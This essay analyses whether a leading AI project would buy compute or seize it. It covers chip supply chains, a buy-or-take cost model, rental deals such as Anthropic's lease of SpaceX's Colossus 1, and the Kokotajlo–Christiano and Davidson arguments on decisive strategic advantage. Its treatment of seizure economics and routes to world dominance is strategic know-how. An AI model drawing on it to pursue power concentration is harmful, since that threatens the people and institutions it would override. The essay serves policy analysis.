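# Whether a leading AI project would buy its compute or take it by force

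## What a leading AI project needs and the ways of getting it

Compute is the capacity to run AI calculations. It consists of specialised chips and the memory, networks, electricity and buildings that keep them working. It is the largest expense in AI development. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

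A leading project, meaning the company or state programme with the most capable AI at a given time, owns only a small part of what it depends on. Other firms design most of the chips, fabricate them, supply the memory and generate the power. The project can pay these firms. It could also take what they own, or a government could take it for the project. Most arguments about which it would do depend on two conditions. The first is relative productivity, which is how much more the leader can produce from an input than its current owner can. The second is enforceability, which is how likely others are to stop a taker, punish it or make it pay compensation, and how much it would lose if they did.

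### The parts of the supply and their owners

Five companies design most of the world's AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia's chips provide over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Most of these companies send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to be made. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of advanced fabrication, most of it in Taiwan. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and its chips were roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

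TSMC in turn depends on other companies. The finest patterns on a chip require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. ASML is the clearest case of a bottleneck supplier, a company that sells something essential that nobody else can replace quickly. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging.

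The scarcest part of the AI chip supply chain changes from year to year. Packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and then memory did, with the shortage expected to last through 2027. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. Processor wafers were easier to get. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the supply of advanced wafers in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They already took more than 90% of the packaging and the memory, so there they mostly had to outbid each other.

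Finished chips need a site and a great deal of electricity, about 1,000 watts each at full load. Utilities and grid operators control the connections, public authorities control the permits, and private or public landowners control the land, which is the cheap part. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the American case, a year's delay costs about $550 million of a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. Differences in land and labour costs between countries hardly matter, because computing equipment makes up most of the capital cost and sells at similar prices everywhere. The model rests mostly on public data and on assumptions that the paper calls contestable, but the ranking is believable, and it means that developers will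 pay heavily for a site that has power now.

The installed machines belong mostly to the "hyperscalers", the American companies with the largest data-centre fleets: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million of these, a quarter of the world total, and that all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Measured by location rather than ownership, 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

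The company that owns compute is often not the one that uses it. The estimates below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025, whether or not they owned it.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
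| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's compute overlap so much that nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which had more. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware counted in their figures. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, some of which are also competitors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site from its rival xAI (now SpaceXAI) for up to $15 billion a year.

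The word "owner" is imprecise here, because outside investors hold shares in some data centres through joint ventures and lenders accept others as collateral. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges this but attributes the machines to the technology company. Anyone who seized such a site would be taking from several parties at once, some of them banks or funds with no other stake in AI.

### The installed stock and the yearly flow

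A project can try to get chips that already exist or chips that factories will make next, and the two supplies differ considerably in size. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were running, since installation takes time. The five developers in the table together used about 6 million, probably under half of those running.

Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of the year. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Together, these estimates suggest sales of roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than in all earlier years combined. This projection is rough because the underlying figures are uncertain, but later data are consistent with it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house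 chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of that, and smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises paid the remaining $47.5 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of four buyers at $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Some of that spending goes on buildings and equipment other than AI chips.

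Much of the coming supply of computing hardware is already under contract. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) traces the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory agreements. A newcomer with cash therefore has to wait or persuade another buyer to give up a place in the queue.

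The stock of compute is also more exposed to force than the flow. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites hold 44% of global AI compute. These sites are large and conspicuous, so a government that wanted the machines would know where to send people. The flow depends on continuing work by companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so no single territory contains it.

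*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares compute with oil because both are scarce, concentrated, controllable, and valuable to armies as well as businesses. If anything, the comparison understates how concentrated compute is, since no oil producer ever had a position like that of ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The comparison is less useful for judging what someone would gain by seizing compute, because an oilfield can produce for decades, while a leading AI chip drops out of frontier training about four years after its release. Anyone who seized existing chips but lost the supply of new ones would soon have outdated hardware.

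### Purchase, compelled purchase, seizure and conquest

Purchase means getting an input at a price both sides accept, from an owner who is free to refuse. Renting counts as purchase, since the tenant buys the use of the machines for a time. In a compelled purchase, the owner is not allowed to refuse, but the acquirer pays. Seizure means taking an input against the owner's will without agreed payment, by law, force or theft. Conquest is seizure in which the taker gains control of the territory where the input is.

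Two questions settle most cases: could the owner have said no, and did the acquirer pay? Some arrangements still need an argument.

A priority order is a government order requiring a manufacturer to fill one customer's order ahead of all others. The manufacturer is paid but may not decline, so this is a compelled purchase. Customers whose deliveries are delayed also lose out, and they may not be compensated.

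Despite its name, a hostile takeover is mostly a purchase. The conflict is between the bidder and the target's board, but the shareholders own the company, and each can choose whether to sell. The bidder can force a sale only at the very end, when it holds nearly all the shares and company law lets it buy out the remaining shareholders even if they object.

Suppose a government grants a chipmaker an export licence in return for a share of the revenue. The foreign customer still buys from a willing seller, and the seller can keep its chips if it gives up the foreign market. The government's share works like a tax on the purchase. The policy may be extortionate, but nobody has taken chips by force.

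A sale under threat is the hardest kind to classify because the owner signs and receives money, so on paper it looks like any other deal. A workable test is whether an owner who refuses ends up worse off than if the acquirer had stayed away. An owner who refuses a large customer that threatens to shop elsewhere loses only that customer's business, and so is no worse off. But a state can leave the owner worse off by threatening a blockade, or a special tariff on a company that will not sell. A deal made under that kind of threat is a compelled purchase if the payment is real and a seizure if the payment is only a token.

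Theft by computer intrusion seizes resources without taking territory. An intruder can copy chip designs or a trained model, leaving the owner's version in place, or run programs on the owner's machines until somebody notices. But intrusion can't obtain physical equipment such as lithography machines.

Smuggling often counts as purchase, because the buyer pays the owner for the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These sales wrong the government that banned the export, but not the seller, unless the buyer got the seller's consent by hiding the destination. Epoch AI points out that Chinese customers who rent chips in data centres abroad are generally within the current rules.

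Destroying compute falls under none of the four headings, because the attacker acquires nothing, but it still raises the cost of keeping compute in exposed places. Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate of a nineteen-fold rise in the price of war insurance in the Gulf, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

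### A company, its government and a foreign state

How a project can get what it needs depends heavily on who runs it. A company can buy or rent, lend to its suppliers or take them over. It has almost no lawful way to compel anyone, and if it steals, courts and police can act against its offices, bank accounts and staff.

The company's own government can compel owners within its jurisdiction to provide what the project needs, with or without compensation. US jurisdiction covers Nvidia, all five hyperscalers and most of the world's installed AI compute, but not TSMC's plants in Taiwan, ASML's in the Netherlands or the South Korean memory factories. To get anything from those plants, Washington has to persuade, pay or threaten like any other outsider. A government that commandeers a data centre may also want it for a programme of its own rather than for the company.

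A foreign state has the same powers over owners on its own soil but no legal power over owners elsewhere. Outside its borders, it can steal, conquer, or buy what other governments allow. Whether the leader would take a given set of chips can therefore depend on whether it is a company, that company's government, or a foreign state. A company might never consider robbing a cloud provider whose chips its government could requisition in a week, and neither could gain control of a factory in Taiwan without the consent of people there or a war.

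### The buy-or-take condition

If an input is worth V to the acquirer and its price is p, buying it yields V − p.

Taking saves the price and brings other costs. Some of the value disappears in the capture, through damage or the departure of people who know how to run the thing; call the lost share d, so that (1 − d)V remains. The use of force costs F. With probability q the taker suffers a penalty P, which makes the expected punishment qP. And suppliers who have watched one owner lose everything may stop delivering, so let L be the value of the future supply that the taker forfeits. Taking then yields (1 − d)V − F − qP − L, and it pays better than buying only if

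p > dV + F + qP + L.

Suppose V = 100, p = 60, d = 0.3, F = 5 and qP = 10. If the acquirer also loses future supply worth L = 20 by taking the input, the right-hand side is 30 + 5 + 10 + 20 = 65. This exceeds the price, so buying is better, yielding 40 against 35 for taking. If there is no future supply to lose, L = 0 and the right-hand side falls to 45, so taking yields 55 against 40 for buying. The two options yield the same amount at L = 15. These numbers are only illustrative, and later sections examine each quantity.

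Whether a more productive leader is more tempted to take an input by force depends on how the input is priced. If the price stays at 60 and L = 0, the damage term rises with V, and above V = 150 buying is again the better option because taking would damage too much of something very valuable to the leader. This reverses if the owner can charge according to what the input is worth to the leader. At a price of 0.6V, the price rises twice as fast as the damage, so taking becomes more attractive as the leader becomes more productive. An ordinary seller with many competitors cannot set prices that way, but a bottleneck supplier might.

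The effective price also includes the cost of waiting. If a buyer must queue for a year and the delay costs 5.5% of the input's value, as it does for the American data centre in *The Compute Coalition*, the effective price in the example rises from 60 to 65.5. When L = 20, that is just enough to change the choice from buying to taking, provided the taker gets the input at once.

If the owner will not sell, or a government forbids the sale, the acquirer must choose between taking and going without. In the example with L = 20, taking yields 35 and going without yields nothing, so an acquirer who would have bought at 60 now takes. A real acquirer usually has a fallback, as China has Huawei's chips, so taking must be worth more than that fallback.

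Compelled purchase adds one term, the compensation c that the taker pays. Taking is then worthwhile only when p − c exceeds dV + F + qP + L. At full market compensation, p − c is zero, so a government saves no money by compelling the sale. Its reason must be that the owner refuses to sell or that the queue is too long.

The condition leaves out scruple. People who will not steal at any profit never get as far as the comparison.

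It also assumes that someone will still be able to punish the taker or cut off its supplies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. For a project with such a lead, q would be close to zero, and so would L if the project could keep the factories running without their owners' consent. In the example, the right-hand side would then be 35 (30 lost in capture plus 5 spent on force), compared with a price of 60. An owner who wanted to keep selling to such a project would have to ask for less than 35.

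## When the leader can outbid other users of compute

The buy-or-take condition treats the price of an input as given. In a market, that price depends on what other users would pay, and a leading project can arguably outbid them all. Better algorithms make an hour of compute worth more to the leader than to a rival, so the leader can offer more for the hour than the rival would earn by using it. Owners, including rivals, would then sell or rent their compute to the leader as the highest bidder. A leader that can get compute through such deals has little reason to take it.

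Suppose an hour on one accelerator (an AI chip) is worth $2 to a trailing lab and $4 to the leader. At any rent between those figures, both labs gain even if they dislike each other, because the trailing lab earns more by renting out the accelerator than by using it, and the leader pays less than the hour is worth to it.

The argument can fail if the leader runs out of good uses for compute or lacks the cash to pay for it. Other users may also have reserved the compute under long contracts. And when new chips are scarce, the leader may need the consent of a competitor that would rather not help.

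### Why the most productive user may not win the bidding

A leader may get $4 from each of its first hours of compute and much less from each of its last. Once it has served its customers and run its best experiments, an extra hour may be worth more to someone else. Suppose the value of an extra hour falls as 1/c^b, where c is the compute a lab already has and b measures how quickly returns diminish. If the leader is r times as productive as its rival and b is the same for both, bidding stops when they value the next hour equally, which happens when the leader has r^(1/b) times as much compute as its rival. With r = 2, the leader ends up with two-thirds of the total if b = 1, 80% if b = 0.5 and 94% if b = 0.25. So rivals can keep a good deal of compute even if everyone in the market behaves as the argument predicts.

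Anthropic, at least, seems to have been far from saturation in 2026. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. The company had planned for tenfold, and it had to limit subscribers' usage at busy hours. Its prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), filed in October, said that customers still wanted more than its compute could supply. Research would use more compute even if customers didn't. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%.

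Finance is a more serious obstacle, because a lab must pay for compute now, but the research may not earn money for years. At $3 an hour each, a million accelerators cost $26.3 billion a year. A lab that can raise only $10 billion gets 380,000 of them, however good its algorithms are, and a less productive lab with a rich parent company can buy the rest. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annual revenue at the pace of the second quarter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anyone who finances these contracts is betting that its revenue will keep growing.

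Long contracts can delay a new leader in getting compute. It can't bid for capacity that an owner has already sold unless the holder is willing to sublet it. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the compute a lab has today depends on how promising it looked back then. If the lead changes every few months, the compute will often be held by the lab that looked most promising a year earlier. Long contracts also protect a leader that signed early, since nobody can outbid it for capacity it has reserved.

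Outbidding other users matters mainly when chips are scarce, because if factories could make as many as anyone would pay for, the leader would order more from Nvidia. In a shortage, a higher bid mostly raises the price and moves chips from one user to another. Owners then capture much of the extra value the leader gets from compute, because an owner who knows that an hour of compute is worth $4 to the tenant need not accept $2.10. The leader also becomes dependent on competitors that already have compute. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs".

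### Refusing to rent to a rival

Suppose the leader that gets $4 from an hour of compute wants to rent one million accelerators for a year from the trailing lab that gets $2. That is 8.76 billion hours, so the deal creates about $17.5 billion for the two to share. But suppose the trailing lab is also competing for a prize it values at $1 trillion, perhaps the profits from the first AI system that can replace most office workers. If it thinks the deal cuts its chance of winning by two percentage points, it expects to lose $20 billion, so it would refuse even if it were offered the whole $17.5 billion.

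In this illustrative example, a small expected loss is enough to block a deal. The lab expects renting out its chips to lower its chance of winning the race by two percentage points. This raises its reservation price, the lowest rent it will accept, from $2 an hour to $4.28, just above what the hour is worth to the leader. If the lab expected to lose 1.7 points instead, it could agree. Nobody can estimate their chance of winning such a race to within a third of a percentage point, so whether the lab rents out its chips may depend on the mood of a few executives.

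This calculation omits where the lost two points go. If they all go to the leader, and the prize is also worth $1 trillion to the leader, then the leader gains another $20 billion. It would then pay up to $6.28 an hour, so the two labs could again agree on a price. A refusal therefore needs another explanation. Part of the lost chance might go to a third lab that pays nothing. The leader might be unable to raise cash against a prize it hasn't won yet. Or the trailing lab might care who wins, because it thinks the leader would do something terrible with the prize.

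A leader that is short of cash can pay in shares. If the two points go to the leader, a trailing lab that owned about 12.4% of it would get back $2.5 billion of its $20 billion loss, just enough to make the deal possible. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in roughly this position, since all three invest in Anthropic, rent compute to it and compete with it. Owning shares probably makes them more willing to supply Anthropic, but it also gives them a reason to want Anthropic to stay dependent on them.

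A trailing lab gains nothing by refusing to rent its compute to the leader if the leader can rent the same machines elsewhere. The lab loses the rent, and its chance of winning the race falls anyway. If several rivals own compute and each expects the others to rent theirs out, they may all do so, even though each would prefer that they all refuse. Cloud companies without a frontier model aren't in the race, so they don't have a chance of winning to protect. I expect refusals mainly where a few rivals hold nearly all the spare compute and believe the race is close.

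### The argument between Kokotajlo and Christiano

So far the leader has paid for compute with what it earns or expects to earn. It might instead keep its technology secret, so that nobody can copy it, and fund itself with other people's money. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leading project could do this for about five years. He was responding to people who expected AI to develop across many competing projects, with no sudden jump by any one project. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described such a future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted that description but still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

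In Kokotajlo's model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or hoards them. Each can use all public knowledge plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. Its lead then grows because knowledge speeds up research. A project that hoards gives up income from products it could have sold, but Kokotajlo thought that investors, a parent company or a government would cover the loss. His example was DeepMind, which had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year.

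Christiano objected that a company lets others use its technology because they pay, and the payments fund more research. A project that refuses to sell has less money than a competitor that sells, so it falls behind in compute and eventually in technology. He also doubted that a project could hold more compute than everyone else combined. If compute drives AI progress and AI is very valuable, people would already be spending a large part of the world's money on compute. A project with most of the world's compute would therefore account for a large share of world spending, and Christiano would call such a project a coalition of states.

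Kokotajlo replied that the leader only needed more compute than any other single project, which is much easier. He conceded the point about income for the long run, but not for the next few years. That position is harder to defend if the economy is growing very fast, as he recognised during the discussion. Backers who could afford the leading project this year may be poor in three years compared with those who invested in companies with sales. He suggested that a government could tax the whole economy and give the money to a project that hoards its discoveries. The project's budget would then grow along with the AI industry, and its competitors would help to pay for it. I think this answers the point about income, provided that the government can collect the tax without driving the industry away. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war, but he had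 doubts about companies.

Another participant suggested selling the service while keeping the method secret, as Google does with search. AI companies now do this, but customers can learn from what they buy. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), a Chinese business article, relays a report that xAI spent months training its own coding model on the output of Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic cut off access, xAI's engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and a reseller.

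Kokotajlo later found a mistake that his critics had missed, and wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that "my original argument was wrong." (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.) He had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that the second project lacks, and the second project gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold, the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. Staying three years ahead would require a lead of 3,000 ideas, which is very hard to build for a project that produces only a small part of the world's progress.

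Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain the power to dominate. A commenter asked whether that power depends on the number of ideas rather than the time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it does, the mistake weakens his conclusion less than it seems to.

The correction makes bidding for compute more important, because a leader now has to raise its share of the world's research just to stay the same amount of time ahead. No company was close to dominating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the largest user among the five leading developers, used 11% to 15% of the compute running then.

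### Contracts, prices and who paid

Anthropic's prospectus shows in unusual detail what a leading project buys. In June, Axios placed the company ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead could be short-lived (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). The table below follows Tom's Hardware's summary of the October filing, except for Google's minimum. That figure comes from an amended filing in November, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

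| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount ($ billion) | Until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPU equipment | About 161.2 | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | TPU capacity | At least 121.3 | 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia capacity | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Amazon's Trainium chips | At least 110.0 | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
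| Microsoft | Nvidia capacity | At least 44.9 | 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia capacity | Up to 44.6 | 2033 | Only for a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia capacity | About 41.3 | 2034 | In part, if Lambda fails to secure a site |

Some of these amounts are minimums and others are ceilings, so their sum means little and published totals range from $518 billion to $807 billion. The $518 billion total came from an earlier draft of the prospectus. A more useful figure, which IBTimes UK repeats from Reuters in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, is that about 80% of that total was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the compute.

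AI labs compete for memory mostly through chip companies, so a lab that suddenly needed more would be bidding against multi-year agreements that Nvidia has already signed.

Two SpaceX contracts give a rough idea of rental prices. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to Huxiu. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour if the chips are always available. Anthropic's first SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month. Spread over the roughly 220,000 chips of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, that is at most $7.80 per chip-hour, and less if one counts the part of a second site that the contract also covers. The chips differ, and both rents include power, buildings and networks, so one can't tell from the gap between the contracts whether prices rose. But both prices are far above the $4 in the example. Anthropic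 also told investors that it pays more per unit when it has to buy at short notice, as one would expect when most capacity is already under contract.

OpenAI paid for much of its compute in 2025 with outside money. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which were payments to Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites these accounts from Ed Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified. Anthropic had a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but it also relies on outside money for the compute it has ordered. It raised $65 billion in the spring at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Forlini lists possible financing from Anthropic's suppliers, with $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.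 The IPO could raise up to $100 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

Kokotajlo was right that investors would tolerate enormous losses for years. But OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to their models, so neither is the hoarder he had in mind, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that hoarding has become expensive. A project with no sales that wanted to spend $103 billion a year would have to raise more each year than the $86 billion SpaceX raised in June 2026 in the largest IPO ever. Private investors seem unlikely to fund that for long. Google could, since $103 billion is about half of its planned capital spending for 2026, and so could a large government. Christiano's argument on this point has held up well for independent companies but less well for a lab inside a giant one.

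### SpaceX rents its machines to Anthropic

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is a confirmed case of a trailing lab renting its machines to a stronger one. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had built the data centre to develop Grok, its competitor to Claude. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, agreed the lease in May and disclosed the terms in its prospectus. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side may leave on 90 days' notice, according to the passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Further deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expects in December.

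SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting out compute, as Sriram (2026) reports in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. One customer provided 34.5% of the company's total revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX did not name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

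People at SpaceX seem to have known that the company was behind in AI. In August, Musk temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report that IBTimes UK summarises in *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. He also told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. In November, the president of the AI division told employees that they were falling behind Anthropic.

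Much of this fits the outbidding argument. Colossus ran at less than half its capacity in 2025, so an hour of its compute was worth little to its owner. Its mix of chip generations also made it awkward for training, which Tom's Hardware, in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, suggests was a key reason for the lease. Anthropic wanted the machines mainly for inference (running finished models for customers), where mixed chips cause fewer problems. SpaceX was also short of staff. Huxiu reports that SpaceX's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training, had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year.

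But there are other explanations for the lease. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and a large paying tenant made it look better to investors. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks this motive, Anthropic's shortage of compute and SpaceX's skill at building data centres all probably played a part. That seems right to me, so the lease is weaker evidence about algorithms than it first appears.

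Musk's dislike of Anthropic did not stop him from leasing it Colossus 1. He had called the company "evil" earlier in the year, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. But he said he was comfortable with the lease because training had already moved to Colossus 2, and he reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, calls that a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

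The later contracts are harder to dismiss as SpaceX renting out spare machines. The rent is $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. If SpaceX valued the AI prize at $1 trillion, as in the example, and cared only about money, it would accept that rent only if it expected the deals to lower its chance of winning by less than 3.7 percentage points a year, and by less still after subtracting what it could have earned with the chips. Perhaps it thinks its chance is small anyway, or that Anthropic would have found the compute elsewhere. Or it may be changing businesses. It also rents to Google and to Reflection AI, which pays $150 million a month (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). In the third quarter, $16.4 billion of SpaceX's $19.6 billion in capital spending went to AI. If SpaceX is building data centres to rent them out, its willingness to serve Anthropic is little evidence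 of what a determined rival would do.

### The most productive user or the best financed

New compute has mostly gone to the best financed buyers, the hyperscalers, and most independent labs can get large amounts only by renting. OpenAI had its compute in 2025 well before its revenue could pay for it. The money went to these companies before there was any proof of higher productivity, though this does not show that it went to the wrong places.

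The SpaceX leases are different because SpaceX had plenty of money. It spent $12.7 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, and then raised $86 billion in its IPO. It could have afforded to leave Colossus 1 half empty. SpaceX leased the machines to Anthropic because Anthropic could earn more from them, as the outbidding argument predicts.

A lab can earn more from its compute without using better algorithms. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and part of that rise must come from better models. But the company had fixed its capacity a year or more ahead, so when demand surged, each machine brought in more revenue whether or not the algorithms had improved. The figure is also an average over all of Anthropic's compute, while the price a lab can offer depends on what it would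 get from one more hour of compute.

Over time, a lab's productivity and its finances become hard to separate, because a lab that gets more from its compute can become one of the best financed within a year, if investors notice and suppliers still have compute to sell. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, and investors who saw that growth gave it the money to order more compute.

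Either side can leave the SpaceX leases on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in 2027. If Grok has caught up by then, both an hour on those machines and its chance at the prize will be worth more to SpaceX. Anthropic would have to pay more to keep the machines or find the capacity elsewhere.

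## Whether buying alone could carry a project past the rest of the world

A leader that outbids everyone else for compute still controls only part of one industry. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that the country ahead in AI might come to produce over 99% of the world's output through growth and trade, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. That would be a peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson called the argument speculative, and he left aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. He also thought a single company could conceivably do the same, though he would bet against it.

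### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Davidson expects this to change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do people's mental work and, through robots, their physical work. Today, a country can't quickly use its output to make more workers. With AGI it can, and the new workers produce more output, which can be used to make still more workers. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

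He illustrates the idea with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with 3 and 2 units of output, they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year. After 20 years they produce 7.5 and 3.3 units, and after 33 years they produce 300 and 5.9. Over those 33 years, the larger country's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 98%.

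No real economy could follow that formula for long, because output becomes infinite in the 34th year. But a leader can pull far ahead with much slower growth. At 3% growth, a country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once both are doubling their output every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

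All this assumes the rival has to retrace the leader's path on its own. When Kokotajlo corrected his 2019 argument, he assumed instead that everyone's research speeds up together, in which case a lead of several years can shrink to a few months. Which assumption is more accurate depends on how much countries trade with and copy each other.

### Why the threshold is half of world output

Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. A German robot factory can use American software and Chilean copper, so its growth depends on what its suppliers produce as well as on what Germany produces. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to get ahead without trading while all the other countries traded with each other, their combined economy would be three times the size of the American one and would outgrow it.

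The position reverses once a country has more than half of world output. A country with 51% could stop trading with the other 49% and still pull ahead, so it could use a credible threat to stop to insist on terms that preserve its lead. A country with 25% can't make that threat credibly, because its share would shrink towards zero if it stopped trading. Davidson also doubts that the United States could reach half by striking clever deals with one country after another, because the natural bargain divides the gains so that everyone's share stays roughly the same, and a century of trade has not given America a majority.

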